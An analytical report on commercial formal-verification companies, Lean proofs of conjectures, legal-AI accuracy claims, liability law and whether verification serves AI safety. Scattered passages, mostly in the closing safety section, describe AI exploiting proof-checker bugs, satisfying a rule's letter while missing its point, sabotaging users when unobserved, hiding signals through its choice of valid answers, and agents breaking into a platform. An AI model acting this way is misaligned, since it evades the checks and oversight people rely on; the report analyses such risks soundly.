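Lean accepts a proof of this. A literal translation, "if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd", makes the flaw obvious, since 4 isn't prime. But a translator trying to be helpful might silently restore the intended meaning. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on 100 conjectures and had Lean certificates for the nine open ones that it settled. To guard against silent corrections, the paper used one model to translate the Lean into literal English, with instructions to keep any errors, and a second to compare the result with the original conjecture.

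Reading back only the theorem misses errors in the definitions it uses. One of Qiu and colleagues' examples concerns a random quantity that changes in steps, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The average change at each step, given everything known beforehand, has to be zero. A definition in the first Lean version was off by one step, so it treated the result of each bet as known before the bet was made. A fair bet with a known result must pay nothing, so the theorem applied only to gamblers whose winnings never change.

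Qiu and colleagues gave six language models 197 Lean statements and the definitions they depend on. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83% correctly. Calling every statement wrong would have scored 56%, because 110 of them were wrong. The researchers had looked for suspicious cases, so this doesn't show how common errors are. The correct answers came mostly from another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and a person decided only the cases where Astra was unsure. Sol's score may therefore be inflated by the two related models making the same mistakes. AI review can find many errors cheaply, but it misses too many for a buyer to rely on it alone.

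### Axioms, assumptions and kernels

Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses. This matters because a single false axiom is enough to prove anything:

```
axiom helper : (2 : Nat) = 3

theorem first : (10 : Nat) < 5 :=
  absurd helper (by decide)

theorem second (h : (2 : Nat) = 3) : (10 : Nat) < 5 :=
  absurd h (by decide)
```

The command `#print axioms first` reports that the first theorem depends on `helper`, so an auditor would reject it. The same command shows no problem with the second theorem, because that theorem makes the false claim that 2 equals 3 as an assumption in its statement (`h`), not as an axiom. The second theorem is true but worthless, since it only describes what would follow if 2 equaled 3.

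An axiom audit would therefore flag the three published theorems assumed in Axiom's proof of the extended Riemann hypotheses, but not the impossible prime in Naskręcki's example. To catch the impossible prime, someone should ask for a case that satisfies every assumption. But such a case doesn't show that the assumptions hold in practice. An engineer who assumes that two parts of a chip never send requests at the same time can easily produce one, even if the parts sometimes do so on the real chip.

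Independent checkers protect against bugs in any one kernel, but Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit bugs in two. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the risk that AI systems would exploit bugs in Lean as one reason its benchmark of open problems isn't built around Lean.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also takes this risk seriously. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls past kernel bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. But he saw no sign of this in the 17.4 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis. As of November 20, he knew of several AI results that had needed a retraction, but none of them had a Lean certificate.

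That is a good record, but it covers only errors that lead to retractions. A theorem that states something other than what was intended is still true, so nobody has to retract it. Checking it with more kernels wouldn't catch the mistake, because each would check the same wrong statement.

### When the checked proof isn't the one people read

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate the last premise with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 this product equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted its proof.

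The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is similar but subtler. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the data it comes from, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper's own argument is wrong. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative estimate in other work is relying on a result that Lean hasn't checked.

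The usual checks don't detect this, because the statement, the axioms and the kernel can all be fine. Someone has to compare the two arguments step by step. For software, the equivalent is confirming that the program in use is exactly the one in the theorem. This is much easier, because a company can compare the files.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Lawyers heard similar promises before the current verification products existed. LexisNexis advertised its Lexis+ AI research tool as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Such tools search a database of real cases and laws, then have a language model write an answer from what they find. A busy lawyer could easily mistake this promise about the citations for one about the answers.

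A 2024 Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested these tools on just over 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Access to a database helped, but only 65% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 42% of Westlaw's were both correct and complete.

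In one example, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. A link to the old case would still have met the advertised claim, because the case is real. Amazon's service has the same limitation if a customer's policy is out of date.

Thomson Reuters at first refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, so they tested another of its products, and critics called the comparison unfair. The company then gave the researchers access, and Westlaw did worse than Lexis. Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests. Both results could be right, because the researchers deliberately included difficult questions and some with false premises, which a typical customer might ask less often.

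The figures are now out of date. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools with lawyers on legal research questions. The AI tools scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%, though neither Lexis+ AI nor Westlaw took part. A score of 78% is far from "hallucination-free", though today's models should do better.

### The Pieces settlement in Texas

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

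By the calculation in the previous section, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe".

For five years, Pieces must either define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor confirm the claim. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products. The terms bind only Pieces, but they would be a reasonable standard for companies selling verified AI, and Amazon's undefined "up to 99%" wouldn't meet it.

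### Questions for a vendor

- What exact statement did the checker accept, and who, other than the AI, compared it and its definitions with what we asked for?
- Which assumptions and axioms does the proof use, and can you show us a realistic case that satisfies all the assumptions?
- Which checkers accepted the proof, and can we run them ourselves?
- Is the version you verified exactly the one we will run or read, and what happens to the proof when either of us changes it?
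- How often does the product give no verdict, how often does it approve something wrong, and what test produced those figures?

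## Who pays for verified AI, and can specialist companies compete with the large laboratories?

Venture capital has paid for most of the newer companies' work so far. Harmonic and Axiom are each valued at about $1.5 billion, although neither has published any revenue. The table covers six of the companies:

| Company | Latest round | Date | Valuation | Lead investor | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
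| Harmonic | $120 million, Series C | November 2025 | $1.45 billion | Ribbit Capital | Undisclosed |
| Axiom | $200 million, Series A | March 2026 | $1.6 billion | Menlo Ventures | None in early 2026 |
| &Truth | $70 million, seed | October 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Math Inc. | $15 million, seed (unconfirmed) | March 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Sequent | $2.2 million, pre-seed | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Frachtis and Metaplanet | Undisclosed |
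| Imandra | $5 million, seed (latest confirmed) | April 2019 | Undisclosed | AlbionVC, IQ Capital and LiveOak | Undisclosed |

Harmonic's figures come from its own *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported earlier rounds of $75 million and $100 million, which bring the company's total to $295 million. Nvidia joined the latest round in January 2026. Harmonic then had fewer than 30 employees, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026), so investors valued it at more than $48 million per employee. It planned to expand to 50–75 people but spend much of the money on computing.

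Sources disagree about the size of Axiom's funding round in early 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports a round of more than $100 million in February at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Madrona, one of Axiom's investors, confirms in *Axiom Math and the Founders Who Work at the Frontier* the $200 million that the company announced in March. Sacra probably picked up an early report of the same round. Axiom had raised $64 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $300 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). Its valuation therefore rose about fivefold in five months, and Sacra reports that it had no revenue during that time.

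The figure for Math Inc. comes from VCBacked's database entry *Math*. The entry doesn't list the venture firm Hack VC, which has announced an investment of undisclosed size, so the real total may be higher.

Databases also disagree about how much Imandra has raised. AlbionVC's *Imandra raises $5m Seed funding round* confirms the seed investment, and London TechWatch (2019) put the company's total funding at $7.6 million. VCBacked now gives $9.0 million and lists a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) from April 2024. Simplify gives $19.2 million, about $10 million more than VCBacked lists. The lower figure fits the 2019 total better. Raising so little isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a company with paying customers needs less money from investors.

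If investors pay ten times a company's annual revenue, Axiom would need revenue of $160 million a year to justify its $1.6 billion valuation. It would take about 16,700 customers on Imandra's most expensive published plan, which costs $799 a month, to bring in that much.

### What Amazon charges for a million answers

AWS charges $0.17 per 1,000 "text units" for each policy it checks the text against, according to its *Amazon Bedrock* price list. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, and AWS rounds each piece of text up to a whole number of units, so a 200-character question costs as much as a 1,000-character one.

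| Text checked for each answer | Text units | Cost of a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| An answer of up to 1,000 characters | 1 | $170 |
| A 200-character question and a 1,500-character answer | 3 | $510 |
| The same question and answer, checked against two policies | 3 per policy | $1,020 |
| A medical case with 7,000 characters in three parts | 8 | $1,360 |

The medical case is AWS's own example, in which a company checks 5,000 cases a month for $6.80. The chatbot's answers and any repeated checks cost extra. If half of the million answers in the second row needed one rewrite and a second check, the bill for checks would rise from $510 to $765.

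This is very cheap. Amazon's filter for harmful content, which doesn't prove anything, costs almost as much, at $0.15 per 1,000 units. A thousand full units hold about 250,000 tokens of English, and on the same price list, having the language model Grok 4.3 just read that much would cost about $0.31. Amazon's check costs roughly half that, even though in An and colleagues' version three models translate each answer before the solver starts. Amazon may use much cheaper models, or may accept a low profit on the checks because they encourage companies to run their chatbots on its cloud.

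A startup can't easily compete with a price of $510 per million answers. At that price, Axiom would have to check more than 300 billion answers a year to earn $160 million. To justify their valuations, specialist companies need customers for whom one proof is worth thousands of dollars.

### Licences, experts and government contracts

Programmers could use Harmonic's Aristotle for free in January 2026, and Axios reported that the company wasn't ready to announce how or when it would charge. By October it had usage-based pricing. Customers may want to ask whether they also pay for searches that end without a proof or a counterexample. Sacra expects Axiom to combine annual licences with charges for computing and sell first to quantitative finance firms.

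The older companies have steadier business models. Imandra sells subscriptions, and the chip-tool vendors sell licences that run for years. Galois and Runtime Verification sell their experts' time, which brings in money from the first project, but they can grow only as fast as they can hire.

Governments pay for some of the research. Math Inc. thanked the military research agency DARPA for supporting its sphere-packing work through a programme called expMath. Dahme writes in *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, a post for Hack VC, that the company also has early work involving Galois, the research institute RAND and a fast-track DARPA contract. HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme that used such contracts, led to more than $100 million in later contracts, but Dahme's examples of the winners include the large defence contractors Anduril and General Atomics. By comparison, Imandra's three awards on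 public record total about $240,000.

Sacra also suggests that Axiom could sell to AI developers, who need problems that a computer can grade when they train models by reinforcement learning. A company could sell them theorem statements for a model to prove, with Lean checking each proof, or finished proofs as examples. Sacra doesn't report any such sales yet. Finished proofs would be hard to sell because the large laboratories now produce millions of lines of their own. Difficult statements that experts have checked should be worth more because that checking still needs people.

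Few paying customers are on record. Dina reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Curve is Sequent's first, and it has a reason to keep paying. Its chief executive, Michael Egorov, says that whenever the code changes, the company can prove that the same limit still protects depositors. Goldman Sachs uses Imandra's models on its trading venue, and BLOX Markets has agreed to use the company's software. Tensordyne and the fusion facility DIII-D have used Harmonic's Aristotle, but neither has disclosed what it paid, if anything.

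Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, expects demand to spread to banks and governments. He argues that they have long relied on keeping their old code secret, which AI-powered attacks are making less effective. This is plausible, but a bank could instead use a general AI model to find and fix bugs, which would cost less than proving that the code has no bugs of a certain kind.

### General models now write the proofs too

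On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many steps a calculation needs. For a matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix, but the new proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the matrix. Both proofs have Lean versions, according to a later post on Scott Aaronson's blog.

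These results threaten the specialists because investors funded Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc. to produce proofs like these. The results are also better evidence about software than the huge formalizations of known mathematics were. Anthropic's project with Theorem and Google DeepMind's work on Signal show that the laboratories can already apply their models to real programs.

When Menlo Ventures led Axiom's round in March, its partners Matt Kraning and C.C. Gong argued that language models produce plausible outputs, not provably correct ones, and that the next generation won't fix this because it is a feature of the architecture (SiliconANGLE, *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe*, 2026). They are right that a language model's output is not a proof, but Claude can submit its work to Lean just as AxiomProver does, and Lean is free. Their argument therefore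 supports using a proof checker much more strongly than it supports buying from a specialist.

After a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, Ken Ono of Axiom told Axios that his company's work was "complementary, but different", because Axiom paired ordinary papers with proofs in Lean. But by October OpenAI was also publishing Lean certificates with many of its papers, and in November both companies released Lean proofs of famous conjectures.

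Axiom has not fallen far behind, though. Its proof of extended versions of the Riemann hypothesis came nine days after Alpöge's announcement and drew on the same method. This shows that a specialist can build quickly on a laboratory's result, but not that the specialist is ahead.

The companies' plans have also changed. In October 2025 Axiom presented itself mainly as building an "AI mathematician", but by March it was promising to make AI-generated code safe. Harmonic moved into C and Verilog in October. Sacra warns that general models could erode the premium for specialized verification before Axiom establishes itself. It therefore makes sense for both companies to look for customers outside mathematics.

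### What specialists can offer that a laboratory can't

Specialist companies' most obvious selling point is independence. A customer may not want the company that sells a coding agent to judge whether the agent's code is correct. But Kim reports that Ilya Sergey, a co-founder of &Truth, says trust in software should rest on proof that anyone can check, not on "any company's word, including ours". By that standard, Claude's proof is as good as &Truth's if the same kernel accepts both.

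Independence matters more for the specification. An AI developer may prefer to prove properties that its model's code already satisfies, and an outsider has less reason to overlook those it might not. Customers could pay a specialist to decide what to prove, then use a general model to prove it. That work would be worthwhile, but it is closer to consulting than to the kind of software business that investors value at $1.6 billion.

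Knowledge of an industry seems to be a stronger advantage. Imandra has spent more than a decade modelling the rules of trading venues, and those models remain useful as long as the venues keep the same rules. Cooper, of Sequent, leads development of a programming language for the contracts his company verifies. The large laboratories have little reason to learn the details of every exchange's order types. But an exchange's own staff already know those details, and a good general AI model could help them write the specification without a specialist.

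Dahme's main argument for Math Inc. is its private library of formalized mathematics. Each project extends the library, which helps train better agents that can then formalize harder results. He notes that Gauss's largest projects grew from 3,500 lines of Lean in June 2025 to 25,000 in September and 200,000 in February 2026, and that each project took three weeks. He also writes that Math Inc.'s rivals can't match it on very long proofs.

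They matched it within months. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 87 times as long as the sphere-packing code, and Axiom's classification of finite simple groups is more than 200 times as long. Line counts are a poor measure of quality, but Dahme uses them himself. He also says that Gauss formalized sphere packing with "no humans in the loop", although in eight dimensions it built on a human team's blueprint and code.

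Private libraries are also hard to protect. Axiom is publishing its version of the Stacks Project, and &Truth plans to open-source its foundational libraries, so the laboratories' models will be able to use both. Mathematicians can regenerate some large proofs in days. A library is most valuable when people have reviewed its definitions, which is more likely if it is public.

Dahme proposes that Math Inc. use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A customer could then confirm that Math Inc. has a valid proof without receiving the code. This could work, because customers rarely need to read a proof. But Math Inc. would still have to disclose the theorem and every definition it depends on, because otherwise the customer couldn't tell what had been proved.

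### Cadence, coding agents and who pays for a failure

Math Inc.'s backers hope it will become as hard to avoid as Cadence, whose tools companies use in approving chips for manufacture. Dahme acknowledges that chip companies treat verification as mandatory, while no general rule requires anyone to verify AI-written software. He calls the hope that such verification will become normal "the central bet".

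The tools that programmers already use are the natural place to add verification. Claude Code can run Lean as part of an ordinary programming task, and GitHub has a prototype that checks an agent's code with Verus. Amazon's customers can add automated reasoning to a chatbot through the same service that provides the chatbot's other filters. Sacra notes that Google can undercut smaller companies on price and that Microsoft can include such features in products that businesses already buy.

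Sacra expects customers to find it hard to leave Axiom once they have built its proofs into their trading models, but I doubt the proofs themselves will keep them there. A customer who owns a Lean specification and its proof can take both to another company, whose AI can repair the proof when the code changes. The open format that makes a proof trustworthy also makes the supplier easier to replace. A specialist could keep customers by writing its specifications in a private format, but they would then have to trust its claims without being able to check them.

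A specialist would stand out if it promised to pay when software breaks a rule that the company had supposedly proved. That promise would depend on the company's ability to pay. The 2023 attack on Curve and other projects cost more than $60 million, about 27 times what Sequent has just raised. A small company would need an insurer, which would want to know how often specifications are wrong, and nobody in this market publishes that figure. Larger vendors are better able to offer this protection.

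### Building on a competitor's models

Many specialists already depend on the laboratories. Theorem worked with Anthropic on the 123 open-source libraries, and Claude wrote the proofs. Sergey used Claude for his proof about the Move compiler. According to Parsers VC, Imandra launched a platform in June 2025 that adds logical reasoning to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. AdaCore lets customers connect their own agents to its tools. Even Harmonic, which trains its own prover, started from an existing language model.

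Using the laboratories' models saves specialists the cost of training a frontier model, and their products improve whenever the laboratories release a better one. But their supplier can also raise its prices or sell the same service itself. Anthropic learned a lot about verifying software from its project with Theorem, and no technical barrier would stop it from doing the next one alone.

The threat from general models depends on what the specialist owns. If it is mainly a better prover, as with Harmonic and Axiom, each new general model makes it less valuable. Imandra and Sequent work from rules that trading venues and exchanges have reason to care about, so a better model mostly lowers the cost of their proofs. They have raised far less money than Harmonic and Axiom but need far less revenue to survive.

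## Do commercial incentives serve AI safety?

Some verification companies present their business as good for AI safety as well as profitable. That argument has four premises:

1. Buyers will pay for correctness.
2. What they pay for includes what safety needs.
3. Methods that work on code and mathematics will extend to advanced AI systems.
4. The companies' work reduces risk more than it adds.

### Who bears the cost of a failure?

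Chipmakers are the best evidence for the first premise, because they pay for their own failures, as Intel did with its faulty Pentiums. But most software makers don't bear the full cost of theirs. Suppose a company expects a certain kind of bug to cost its users €1 million and itself €50,000 in lost sales, and a proof ruling out the bug costs €200,000. The proof would save more than it costs overall, but the company would lose €150,000 by paying for it.

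The company could change its mind if AI brought the price of the proof below €50,000, which seems likely for many programs, or if the law made the company pay for its users' losses.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, does some of this. It treats software as a product, and applies to products first sold or used after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, though:

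| Failure | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An insulin pump gives a patient an overdose | Yes, for personal injury |
| An app wipes somebody's family photographs | Yes, for the loss of private data |
| A flaw destroys a company's customer records | No, because the data are professional |
| Thieves exploit a flaw in a blockchain contract | Probably not, because the loss is financial |
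| A chatbot misstates a refund policy | No, because the loss is financial |

Sequent and Amazon sell protection against failures like the last two, and the trading venues that use Imandra also mainly risk money, so the directive will do little to increase demand in those markets. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. A company that sells one under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and JPMorgan leaves customers to bear an agent's losses. Makers of medical devices, cars and consumer apps have more reason to buy proofs.

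A proof won't necessarily protect a company in court. Suppose the pump's maker has proved that the pump never exceeds a maximum dose, but the maximum was too high for a child. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, as this pump is. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, presumably including the specification. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. A judge could therefore read a weak specification that nobody outside the company had seen.

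Cheaper proofs may also weaken a defence that lets a company escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That will be harder to argue about a bug that a widely available prover would have found. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland doesn't allow this defence.

But disclosure could discourage companies from using a prover. Harmonic's Aristotle reports some properties as unresolved, and a claimant's lawyer would want that list. A company that never ran a prover has no such list to disclose. The directive limits the advantage of having no list, because the court can presume a defect if the case is too complex for the claimant to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

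A verification company may be liable if its product is a component of a product that injures someone. A checker that runs inside the finished product could count as a component, while a prover used only during development probably wouldn't. No contract can remove liability to the injured person, but a small software supplier can get the product's maker to agree in advance not to recover the compensation from it, which would suit many startups.

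The rules will also take effect at different times in different countries. Reed Smith reported that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the German press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden's rules were due to start on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

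It is uncertain whether liability for AI will widen. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive a separate AI liability law that the Commission withdrew in 2025, while the centre-right considers the existing AI Act sufficient. In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold the makers and users of advanced models liable for their misuse, partly to give them more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

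### Do buyers ask for what safety needs?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro list problems that are easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct" and whose solution would still make AI less dangerous. They name computer security, blockchains, privacy and critical infrastructure. Companies have since verified software in the first three areas, including the security libraries, Curve's pools and Signal's messaging code. This is good evidence for the second premise, because the same proof can protect a customer's business and make it harder for an AI to break in.

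The paying customer usually decides what goes into the specification, though, and customers' interests don't always match everyone else's. A company that lets an AI agent buy advertising will happily pay for a proof that the agent never exceeds its budget. It gains much less from a proof that the agent never impersonates a real person, because the person impersonated isn't the customer.

Buyers may also be unable to tell a strong guarantee from a weak one. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars. Suppose a strong guarantee costs €100,000 to produce and is worth €150,000 to the buyer, while a weak one costs €10,000 and is worth €20,000. If half the sellers offer strong guarantees, half offer weak ones, and all advertise "formally verified" software, a sensible buyer will pay at most the average value, €85,000. At that price, sellers of strong guarantees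 lose money, so they leave the market or start selling weak ones.

Proofs are much easier to inspect than used cars. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains that users can export a Lean proof and run it through several independent checkers. But both kinds of guarantee in the example could pass every checker, because they differ in what they prove. To tell them apart, the buyer has to examine the specification or pay somebody to do it. AI makes this cheaper, but a buyer who only wants a certificate for marketing has no reason to do it.

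### From secure software to a safe AI

The third premise covers two goals. One is to secure the software around an AI, such as the sandbox that confines it or the program that approves its payments. The other is to prove that the AI's own behaviour is safe, which would require a mathematical description of the AI, the world it acts on, and what counts as harm.

The first is valuable, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face this summer. But an agent with permission to send email can still send a fraudulent message.

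Tegmark and Omohundro propose much more than secure sandboxes. In their plan, AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms, and people, with AI's help, specify what a system must do. AI then writes an ordinary program and a proof that it meets the specification. Computer hardware would check the proof and block any program that lacked one. Most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible.

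They don't expect the market to achieve this alone. They compare it to medicine, where companies pay for clinical trials because the regulator won't let them sell a drug otherwise. Under their proposal, all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to enforce the rule. So even this very optimistic case for proof relies on regulation to create the demand.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Each combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors, as is Clark Barrett, who later co-founded &Truth.

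Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that no engineer has ever proved that a machine will be safe in the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and any model of the physical world is an approximation. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely. Dickson's main example was a machine that makes DNA. To prove that it will never produce a dangerous virus, somebody would have to predict what each sequence does in a human body, but in 2022 researchers could simulate only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine on the bench is the one described in the proof.

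Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid, and the model assumes only that demand will be between 40 and 60 gigawatts. If a proof shows that no line overloads at any level in that range, nobody has to predict the exact demand. A separate program monitors the real grid, and if demand is about to exceed 60 gigawatts, it hands control to a simpler, more cautious system.

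For DNA, Ammann suggests rejecting any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and a small verified program stops the DNA synthesis machine from making anything else. That seems much more achievable, but only because the board would have to judge which sequences are harmless. The proof would show only that the machine follows the list. Omohundro accepts that protecting the machine from physical tampering would need further proofs.

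A dishonest AI could also hide a message in an acceptable answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI can send ten yes-or-no signals through its choice of schedule, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann proposes accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only answer or refuse, which sends at most one such signal. This works for some mathematical problems, but most software specifications allow an enormous number of programs. In those cases, Ammann proposes limiting the number of choices.

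The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" in a comment on the same reply. He objects that its advocates cite simple, closed systems to show it is feasible, but powerful general AI to show it is important. He also thinks that monitoring the system would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This last objection is too harsh, because the guarantee in the grid example depends on demand staying within the range, and the monitor checks that it does. But "guaranteed safe" is a poor name for something with so many conditions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but says that it doesn't replace work on AI safety and that a company offering only such tools couldn't compete with one offering general AI.

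Since this exchange, AI has become far better at writing proofs, as Omohundro predicted. That helps with software, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection. He had accepted that AI would probably improve at proofs, but thought modelling the world and defining harm were the harder problems. Ammann also concedes that natural language is too open for this approach to make chatbots safe. The third premise looks right for sandboxes, for programs that approve an AI's actions, and perhaps for well-understood systems such as power grids. There is still very little evidence that it holds for the general-purpose models that the large laboratories sell.

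The companies' work could be good for safety even if the third premise is mostly false, since secure software is worth having anyway. But their work would then be one protection among several, and the case for it would depend more heavily on the fourth premise.

### Proof checkers as training rewards

Harmonic's goal is "mathematical superintelligence". In its launch announcement, Harmonic said that models with automatically verifiable reasoning would be "fundamentally safe" in ways that current models are not, and that developing them would lead to more powerful AI in other fields. The expected increase in power is a reason to examine the safety claim.

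Harmonic trains Aristotle by reinforcement learning, using Lean's proof checks as the reward. Tudor Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was founded partly on the idea that formal mathematics would make this kind of training more efficient. He said the company's Olympiad result, achieved with far fewer resources than the large laboratories have, confirmed this.

When a model is trained to prove theorems in Lean, the reward depends only on whether the proof is valid. Suppose two models each prove the same 70 of 100 theorems with the same proofs. One would help its users with anything reasonable, and the other would sabotage their work if it thought nobody was checking. Both get the same rewards, so this training does nothing to make the second model more like the first. It does make both better at long chains of reasoning, which are also useful for planning cyberattacks.

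This kind of training has one safety advantage. A model that learns from human grades can learn to write answers that merely look right, and it is much harder to get a wrong proof past Lean's kernel. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement captures what was intended. Dina reports that Sequent's co-founder Ramana Kumar, while at Google DeepMind, studied how AI systems satisfy the letter of a rule while missing its point. Training can reward this behavior if the model also writes the statements it has to prove.

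Vlad Tenev of Harmonic said in the same Cognitive Revolution interview that he wasn't very worried yet, because Aristotle could output only Lean files and couldn't, for instance, access somebody's email. He said that Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected the model to the outside world, and that the company was probably not at "the danger frontier" and could learn from other companies' mistakes.

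Limiting what a model can do is a sensible precaution, but Harmonic has already relaxed its limits on Aristotle by letting it edit files in customers' code repositories. By Tenev's own reasoning, the company should now be taking safety more seriously. The phrase "fundamentally safe" also blurs the difference between a correct answer and a harmless one. A valid proof that an attack on a bank's encryption will work is dangerous because it is correct.

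The companies could also reply that the large laboratories would train their models on proofs anyway. That is probably true, so a small company deserves less blame for speeding up AI. But it also deserves less credit for verifying software, because the laboratories now do that too.

Verification seems to favour defenders in the long run. Ammann notes that an AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, while verified software could end the contest over the bugs it rules out. In the short run, a failed proof can produce an input that crashes the program, which attackers can use against every unpatched copy. A company that mostly secures widely used software probably reduces risk. The case for this is much weaker if the company mostly builds stronger general reasoners, or sells training problems to the laboratories that do.

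### What would hold a company to its promises?

Verification companies and their backers point to several arrangements that are supposed to keep profit and safety aligned. They differ a lot in what they oblige a company to do:

| Arrangement | Example | What it obliges the company to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | &Truth | Weigh a stated public benefit against profit | How much weight the benefit gets |
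| Safety-minded investors | Sequent, &Truth | Nothing, unless the investment contract says so | Almost everything |
| Open-source libraries | &Truth's planned release | Let others use and change what it has released | Whether it maintains the code or releases more |
| Published proofs | Axiom's formalizations | Nothing further, but anyone can check them | Whether the statement was worth proving |
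| Independent audit | One of two options in the Pieces settlement | Give the auditor the access they agreed on | What the auditor may examine and publish |

Kim reports that &Truth is a public benefit corporation funded by leaders in AI safety and venture capital, whom the company didn't name. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, directors of such a company must balance profit, the stated benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They must report to shareholders on the benefit every two years, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The law protects directors who want to put safety first, but it can do little to make other directors do so.

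Investors can be more demanding, but only if they have votes or contractual rights and are willing to use them. Jaan Tallinn, whose firm co-led Sequent's round, has long funded AI safety research. He also led Anthropic's first large round in 2021, and Anthropic now builds some of the world's most powerful models. Whether or not his investment was good for safety, having a safety-minded investor doesn't guarantee that a company will be cautious about capabilities.

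Openness is harder to reverse. A company can stop maintaining an open-source library, but it generally can't take back the copies people already have. Donations also help, though they are voluntary. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* announced support for the organization that develops Lean, the software on which Harmonic's main product depends. The $300,000 is about 0.1% of what Harmonic has raised.

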